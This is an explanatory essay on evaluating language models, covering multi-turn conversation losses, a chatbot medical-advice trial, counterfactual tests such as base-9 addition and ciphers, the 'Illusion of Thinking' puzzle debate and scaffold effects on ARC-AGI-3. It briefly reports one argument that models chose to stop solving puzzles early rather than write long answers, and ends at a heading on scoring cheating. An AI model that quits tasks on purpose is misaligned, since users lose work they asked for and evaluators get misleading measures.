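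The problem persists in newer models. Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of the tasks but revealed the parts in a logical order, which should have made the conversations easier to follow. GPT-5.2's average score still fell from 91% to 49%, and the average for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 95% to 61%.

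Liu and colleagues argue that the models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. They added a mediator, a language model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request before the tested model answers. The mediator followed general rules that another model had derived from a few failed conversations. With its help, GPT-5.2 recovered to 73% and DeepSeek to 82%, which supports their argument.

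They also claim that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem alone, because a vague conversation lacks the necessary information. That may be true of many real conversations, but in this test the user has normally revealed every part of the request by the end. The mediator could hardly have reconstructed so many requests if the facts had been missing.

Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer while details were missing, then to answer as it would have answered the complete request. The model's accuracy on split requests rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

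It is less certain how well these figures apply to real users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that people revealed an average of 56% of what they wanted in their first message, and that a third of their messages only repeated earlier information. Repetition may help a little, since GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59% to 65% when Laban and colleagues made the simulated user restate everything in each message. That was still far below the 93% it scored with complete requests. But real people may never mention a crucial fact, so Laban and colleagues think their test underestimates the loss.

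How a simulated user behaves also depends on which model plays it. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a language model plays a traveller who wants help from an assistant. When GPT-6 Luna played a concise traveller, it mentioned 8.6% of the needs it was supposed to raise, averaged over conversations with 19 assistants. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the same role with one assistant, mentioned 67.1%. An evaluator who used only one simulator could easily mistake its habits for those of concise people.

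### The public and medical advice

Researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute ran a randomised study, published in *Nature Medicine*. According to Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, they worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use either a chatbot or their usual sources, such as a web search. Each participant had to say what the condition might be and what to do next.

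The chatbots used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R. When given the scenarios directly, these models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them, who did no better than the control group. Chatbot users were also less likely than the control group to identify the condition, according to *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article by one of the researchers in Business Standard.

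The study measured how well the model does alone, how well people do without it, and how well they do with it. Benchmarks usually measure only the first. To find out whether the model helps, researchers have to compare the other two, and random assignment makes that comparison strong in this study. The comparison between people and the model alone is less direct, because the model received the complete scenario while the participants had to describe it in their own words.

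A person using a chatbot can go wrong at several points. Suppose 80% of users supply the important facts, the model then names the right condition 80% of the time, and 80% of the users who see the right condition choose it. Only 51% of users would end up with the right answer. Raising the model's accuracy to 100% would increase this to only 64%.

The transcripts contained failures of each kind. Two participants described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a severe headache, which were signs of a bleed on the brain. One called the headache the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. The other called it "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. In other conversations, chatbots named the right condition but participants failed to notice or remember it. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*,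 about half the mistakes seemed to come from the users.

The illnesses in the study were invented, and a Stanford researcher quoted by CNA points out that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. OpenAI replied that its current models are much better at health questions than the one in the study. That may well be true, but it addresses only what the model contributes. The researcher in Business Standard notes that studies of patient triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain.

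### Experience with the subject

If much of the outcome depends on the user, people who know more about a task should get better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked for this pattern in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. About 235,000 people took part in the sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

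A language model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task. An accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. The model also judged whether the session had succeeded, and labeled a success "verified" only if the transcript contained at least one piece of firm evidence, such as a passing test.

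| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

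The expertise figures compare sessions that match in type, subject, month and estimated value. But Anthropic only observed these users, so other differences between novices and experts could explain part of the gap.

The ratings may also exaggerate the gap in success between experts and novices. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and by who corrected whom. A user who asks for tests looks more expert and is more likely to end up with a passing test, which counts towards verified success. A session that goes badly may also make its user look like a novice. The smaller gap in partial success is probably a better guide, although bad sessions may inflate it too.

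The data also don't show how these people would have done without Claude. Experts would probably have done better than novices anyway, so the study doesn't establish whether Claude helps experts more.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) included that missing comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In an eight-week trial, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. They registered their main measure in advance.

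Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core series of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide. The true completion rate with models could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Its members also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish one.

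The effect was smaller than people might have expected from leading models, which had outperformed experts on some written biology tests. Those tests measure what a model can write, but a laboratory task also depends on a person's hands and judgement. The result applies to models from mid-2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them. People might gain more with better models or more practice.

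### Tracing a failure to its cause

The hospital could combine these methods by randomly assigning some nurses to use the model and others to use their normal procedure, giving both groups the same practice problems, and comparing how often they reach the right dose. This would show whether the model helps, but not what causes any failures.

To find out why, the evaluator could replay the failed conversations. She would first change only what the messages reveal about the user, for instance by replacing "I'm a nurse" with "I'm her daughter", and run both versions several times. If accuracy changes, it depends on who is asking. Next she would restore the original description and add any facts the nurse left out. If the model now succeeds, the omission probably caused the error. Finally, she would compare the dose in the model's last message with the one the nurse wrote down. If the model's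 figure was right and the nurse's was wrong, the hospital should work on how the software displays the answer, because a more capable model would not have prevented that mistake.

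## Does a skill survive a change in the content of the task?

A general skill should carry over when the content of a task changes but the procedure stays the same. Many skills carried over only partly in the language models of 2023. Newer models have closed much of the gap on short problems, but reasoning models tested in 2025 still made errors in long procedures, even when researchers gave them every step.

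The dosing problem, for example, could be about fertiliser instead of medicine. If a lawn of 68 square metres needs 15 grams of fertiliser per square metre, from a solution of 40 grams per litre, the arithmetic is the same and the answer is 25.5 litres instead of 25.5 millilitres. A model that gets the dose right and the fertiliser wrong has probably learned something about dosing problems rather than how to multiply and divide.

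### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made a more demanding test by changing a rule of the task. Everyday arithmetic uses base 10, where a column carries when it reaches ten. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 46:

- In the right-hand column, 7 plus 6 is thirteen. In base 10 that is one ten and 3, so you write 3 and carry 1. In base 9 it is one nine and 4, so you write 4 and carry 1.
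- In the left-hand column, 2 plus 4 plus the carried 1 is 7 in both bases.

The answer is 73 in base 10 and 74 in base 9. Someone who understands carrying can do both, while a model that has only learned patterns from base-10 sums will tend to answer 73 in both bases.

Wu and colleagues write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions, such as the number base. They create a counterfactual task by keeping f and changing w. If the two versions are equally hard, a drop in accuracy shows how much the model's skill depends on the usual conditions.

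A model could also add wrongly because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. To check for this, the researchers asked a simpler question under the same instruction, such as which number comes after 28 (30 in base 9). A model that gets this right but still adds wrongly has understood the rule but failed to apply it to addition.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested models on 11 tasks with the usual rules or conditions changed. In one, the model ran programs in an invented version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero. In others, it judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or wrote code to draw objects upside down. The early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did consistently worse under the changed conditions, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. In the upside-down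 drawing task, the share of GPT-3.5's programs that were valid code fell from 99% to 62%.

Models did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen more of them. Similarly, GPT-4 was best at finding chords on a retuned guitar when the tuning was a popular alternative. A fully general skill would probably not work better under popular conditions. Up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

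There was also evidence that the two versions of a task draw on a shared skill. Models that did better under the usual conditions mostly did better under the changed ones, and problems that were harder in one version were harder in the other. Wu and colleagues therefore think that reasoning and recitation can coexist in the same model.

The main objection is that the two versions may not be equally hard. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues accept this, and people might also be slower in base 9. But such small differences could hardly explain a fall in accuracy from near-perfect to almost zero.

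Later models do better. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports a small test of number puzzles in which GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem, whatever the base. Sample answers in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) suggest how a reasoning trace can help. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, one response gives the base-10 answer, 116. Another converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts this back to the correct answer, 146. This method is sound, but it turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, so a model that succeeds this way may still have no general procedure for carrying.

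### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

A model may do worse when the correct answer is an unusual piece of text, even if the rules of the task stay the same. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression*. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of internet text, so the researchers expected models to favour probable text even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

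One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model only has to shift each letter back, which works equally well for a sensible sentence and a jumble of words. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in per cent, on this and other tasks.

| Task | What varied | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
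| Decoding a cipher | the correct answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a sequence of words | the correct answer | 97 | 53 |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | the input | 21 | 11 |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | the version of the game | 42 | 23 |

Some of the decoding errors were fluent sentences. One message, encoded by shifting each letter 12 places in the alphabet, decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced a sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse. It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common online. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

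OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had extra training in reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, found that o1 was substantially better on many of these tasks but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways. The extra training seems to have reduced this sensitivity without removing it. A hospital testing a model on drug doses should therefore include some problems whose correct answers are unusual, since the model could give a more typical figure instead.

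### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They then filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test.

Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on a typical new version. Changing the numbers lowered average accuracy more than changing the names, which made little difference. The overall drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. The researchers suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training, and that models in general match patterns of reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

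Chance alone could produce the gap between Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 versions of the test, which was more than 12 points. GSM-Symbolic argues that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much. But if a model has an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions each will differ by about 16 points on average. A pupil who understood the method but made careless slips could vary just as much.

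*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models, allowing for differences between questions, and found a statistically significant drop in accuracy for only eight. The new problems tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop in several cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen number ranges close to the originals and checked that models could handle the arithmetic, so the two papers disagree about how well these precautions worked. Of the models that still showed a drop, some were poor at arithmetic, others lost track of what each number referred to, and only two seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

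Adding irrelevant details to math problems lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't matter, so the answer is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail generally did not help.

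Newer models seem less sensitive to irrelevant details, though they are still affected by them. On the English problems that Xu and colleagues altered, closed models typically lost less than 10 points even with both new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. The two tests used different problems, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a stronger claim about the limits of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, kept the rules of a puzzle fixed and made it larger, so that the same procedure needed more steps. They used four puzzles:

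- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row must swap sides by sliding and jumping. With n pieces of each colour, this takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
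- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Software checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi (127 and 255 moves), at four pieces of each colour in Checker Jumping (24 moves), and mostly at three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves).

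The models wrote shorter reasoning traces as they neared the point of collapse, although they were usually well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. Larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rarer online, so a model's familiarity with a puzzle may matter more than the length of the solution. This explanation is consistent with the earlier results on unusual number bases and ciphers.

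### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025) soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the experiment had measured how much text the models would write. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution with up to about 12 disks. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain the early failures. Lawsen suggests that models chose to stop, and quotes one that described the pattern and then broke off to avoid a long answer. If so, the failures reflect a disposition to stop early, and the models may still be able to solve the puzzle.

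Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper that the first mistake usually came early. It came around move 40 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of more than 1,000 moves with ten. This is a good answer for those cases, because an illegal move is not a decision to stop.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about lack of space by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, they struggled from four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth. The exact thresholds are uncertain because there were only ten attempts per size, but lack of space was evidently not the only cause of the failures.

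Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, although he admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is well known and probably appears in training data. Either way, writing a correct program doesn't show that a model can carry out the procedure itself, which is a different capability.

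### The impossible crossings

Lawsen also objected, correctly, that the original study had counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and they point out that models were already failing with three.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on puzzles that have a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that it easily solved those with a two-seat boat, which have at most three pairs, and one with a four-seat boat and 100 pairs. The 100-pair puzzle takes many moves but is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The model had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, because the pairs have to separate and few sequences of moves are safe. So not every reasoning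 model of 2025 showed the early collapse in River Crossing, and the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

### What remains of the claim

A model's success rate can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of skill, because a longer task gives it more chances to make an error. A model that makes 99% of its moves correctly would solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) in 73% of attempts, but with eight disks (255 moves) in only 8%. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle in 77% of attempts.

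Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero to try to rule out chance errors, and the model's accuracy still collapsed. But a model can make the same mistake every time, so the test doesn't rule out small errors at individual steps as the cause.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how well models carry out the steps of a task when they are given the plan and the knowledge they need. Larger models completed many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the text. Thinking reduced this effect and let models complete much longer tasks.

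*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) found less encouraging results when it gave models the explicit rules of a finite-state machine, which moves from one state to another according to its input. Performance collapsed as the machines became more complex, even when the models were prompted to think. The studies' results may differ because prompting a model to think is not the same as training it to reason, or because their tasks were different.

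If small errors are the problem, methods that keep them from spreading should help. *LEAD* (2026) describes a method in which the model sees only the current position, makes one move and states the new position, so it no longer sees its earlier mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) combined several methods in a system called MAKER, which solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a task of over a million moves, without a mistake. This result doesn't show that a model could do the same alone.

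The broad claim that reasoning models cannot generalise therefore goes beyond the evidence. Critics have not refuted the narrower finding that several reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple procedure for a few hundred steps in their own text, even when given the instructions. This is a serious weakness in a model that must update a long record in the same way, but it is little evidence of how well a model would solve a dosing problem with two steps.

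### Is language sturdier than thought?

Models may produce these uneven results because they master language more thoroughly than the thinking people do with it. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as the rule that makes "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" right and "the dogs in my bedroom is asleep" wrong. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

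The distinction between formal competence, such as grammar, and functional competence, such as reasoning, comes from neuroscience. Brain areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic or logic. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues argue that next-word prediction is enough to give a model formal competence, but that its functional competence remains uneven and often needs further training or outside tools. Their argument suggests that grammar should hold up in almost any context, while reasoning should vary from one task to the next.

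*BrainBench* (2026) tested models on common-sense questions. Average accuracy ranged from 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint to 95% in the easiest category. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on counting illusions but 73% on physical constraints, the highest score of any model there. GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode scored 47% on negation and exceptions, below the 73% of the much older GPT-4o Mini. The scores differ by multiples of about 7 points, so each is probably based on only a few questions, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o Mini may be partly chance.

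Accuracy in reasoning also varies within a single subject. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses "counterfactual" in a different sense, for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a program doubles its input when a hidden switch is on and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Given 5, it returned 10. To say what it would have returned for 6, a model must first infer that the switch was on. In the easier version, the model is told whether the switch was on. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect on the easier coding questions but got fewer than half of the harder ones right. The harder version needs an extra inference, so this is not a pure test of transfer, but it does show that a model can do very well on one kind of reasoning and poorly on a closely related kind.

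The evidence supports the first half of the hypothesis less well. In one of the 11 tasks from Wu and colleagues, models had to find the subject and verb in English sentences with an altered word order, and they again did worse than with normal English. They might have had difficulty talking about grammar rather than using it. Other languages are a fairer test. In low-resource languages, the leading models that Han and colleagues tested kept nearly all their accuracy in school mathematics but made more translation errors. The open models that Skorobogat and colleagues tested also did far worse at round-trip translation through such languages.

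So in these models, a functional skill seems to survive a change of language better than some formal skills do. This suggests that the amount of relevant training may predict robustness better than whether a skill is formal or functional. The finding does not contradict Mahowald and colleagues, who claimed near-human formal competence only in English.

### New problems and matched problems

Results on two benchmarks are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat familiar patterns. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to another grid. FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems written for the test and mostly kept unpublished. Leading models at first solved few problems on either benchmark, and they now solve most. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain such a large rise, so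 the best models no longer fail just because a problem is new.

To test whether a skill transfers, an evaluator needs two versions of a problem that require the same procedure and are equally hard, one with familiar content and one without. A high score on new problems is not enough, because a model that solves 90% of them might solve either 90% or 50% after a change in content that should make no difference.

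A new problem can also be of a familiar kind. A standard technique may solve a mathematician's question even if that question has never appeared anywhere before. Developers can also train models on many puzzles in the same format as a benchmark. If the format is coloured grids, for example, the models could learn a real and useful skill that works less well elsewhere, and the benchmark score would overstate how broad that skill is.

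Comparing a model's scores on an old test and a new one is not enough to show whether a skill carries over to new questions, because one test may be harder. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. They suggest that the 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data. The human scores make this more plausible, but the models may also have done worse because the two editions contain different questions.

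*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has an arithmetic test with better-matched conditions. Each model adds and multiplies numbers of ten different lengths in base 7 and base 10. Each combination has 50 problems, and the model attempts each problem 32 times. An evaluator can therefore compare the bases at the same length and see whether the gap in accuracy widens as the numbers get longer. A constant gap might mean that the model sometimes forgets which base to use, while a widening one would suggest that it makes more errors at each digit.

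Evaluators could do something similar with the harder benchmarks by recolouring the grids of an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle without changing its rule, or changing the constants in a FrontierMath problem where the same proof still works. People would have to check that the new versions were no harder than the originals. If a model then solved both versions equally often, that would be much better evidence of a general skill than another high score on unfamiliar problems.

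## How much depends on the tools and setting around the model?

On long tasks, changing the software around a model, called a scaffold, can raise its score as much as switching to a better model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. The scoring rules and the kind of document a user requests can also change what an evaluator concludes.

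### How a scaffold works

Suppose the hospital gives its model access to patient records and a calculator, and a nurse asks for a dose without stating the patient's weight. The scaffold runs a loop:

1. It sends the model the nurse's question, a list of the tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a request for an action, such as looking up the patient's weight.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, 68 kg, to the record.
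4. It sends the longer record back to the model, which requests another action or gives its answer.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold must supply anything it will need from earlier steps. This record of earlier steps may eventually outgrow the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The scaffold can then drop the oldest text (truncation) or replace it with a summary (compaction). It can also keep information in files. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, describes a scaffold that adds each new position in a game to a log. Claude Opus 5 could search this log, write short programs and check their results before choosing its next moves.

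The scaffold also enforces limits on time, money and the number of actions. It may retry a failed tool call before the error reaches the model, as it did in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

Better tools can help even when the model and its budget stay the same. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls. With new controls, which let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A difference in success rate this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, although ten attempts with each set of controls are too few to measure its size well.

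### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of games without instructions. Each position is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, sees what changes, and has to work out the rules and the aim. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level.

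The score depends on how efficiently a player completes each level:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the player took, and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

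A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 62.7% of the games. A model could score 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by being very efficient in some games and making no progress in others. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What differed between the two scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward to its next move, but it has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

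OpenAI had already found that these features mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it spent much of its time working out the game again. On the public games, retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI published scores only for the two changes together, so the scores don't show how much each helped.

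ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The table gives the scores, in per cent, on the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish, and the cost of each run in thousands of dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
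| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. With effort held equal, the adapter added 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high effort and 80 at low effort, and it cost less at all three levels.

A comparison between Astra and an older model is fair only if both use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored using the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

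A similar problem affects OpenAI's claim to have overtaken Anthropic in July. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while the 30.2% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) was for the semi-private ones. With the official scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games matters too.

### Which score measures the model?

ARC Prize wants to know how close models are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It argues that an AGI should cope with a minimal interface, and that using the same interface for every model makes the comparison fair. It also worries that a scaffold can contain its designer's knowledge. To demonstrate this, it released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, without working anything out.

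OpenAI replies that it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and that its own products retain that reasoning. On this view, the Standard harness puts Astra at a disadvantage that it would not face with most users.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has accepted part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledges that developers will then use different settings, and accepts this if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

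Chollet's distinction is sensible. Astra's adapter holds no information about the games, so the objection to replaying human moves does not apply to it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW notes that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both could be right, because anyone can use these features with OpenAI's models, but rivals can't use them with their own models.

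TNW also argues that an "assembled system" produced the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But the 62.7% also came from an assembled system, though a simpler one. A shared interface may still favour some models, because a model that has learned to rely on hidden reasoning will lose more when the scaffold discards that reasoning than one that has learned to keep good notes. If every developer supplies its own adapter, a higher score may come from an adapter that handles memory better rather than from a better model.

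On Harding and Sharadin's account, the adapter result is good evidence that Astra has the capability, because success under one set of suitable conditions is enough. The fall to 62.7% measures how robust that capability is when the model loses its earlier reasoning. The adapter result is more relevant to a company that will use OpenAI's recommended settings, while a company whose software discards the reasoning should expect a result closer to the Standard one.

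### More reasoning and longer inputs

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the Standard harness, but with the adapter, all six scores were within about 3 points of each other. The adapter scores had little room left to improve, and the model probably needed less effort on each move because it could build on earlier reasoning. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences between the adapter scores may be due to chance.

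Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning on the Standard harness. This may be because, without hidden reasoning, it worked through more of the task in its visible replies, which the harness carried forward. Comparing its notes at the two settings could test this.

Claude Opus 5 also gained little from extra effort where its scores were already high. Moving from high to maximum effort raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 88.3% to 90.4%, while its score on ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of grid puzzles, stayed at 97.5%. More effort recovered little of the performance Claude Opus 4.7 lost when it worked as an agent in languages other than English.

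The effect of longer inputs is harder to isolate. OpenAI says a fuller context window can slightly impair performance, but gives no figure. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, found Astra worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long texts. The ARC-AGI-3 results can't isolate the effect of length, because compaction changes both how much text the model receives and which information it keeps.

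To test length alone, the hospital's evaluator could put the same dosing problem in a short record and in one with hundreds of pages of irrelevant notes. She would also move the weight and concentration to different places in the long record, since a model might find a fact near the end more easily than one in the middle. If the model reported both numbers correctly but still miscalculated the dose, the extra text would be interfering with its reasoning rather than its ability to find the numbers.

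### How should an evaluator score cheating?

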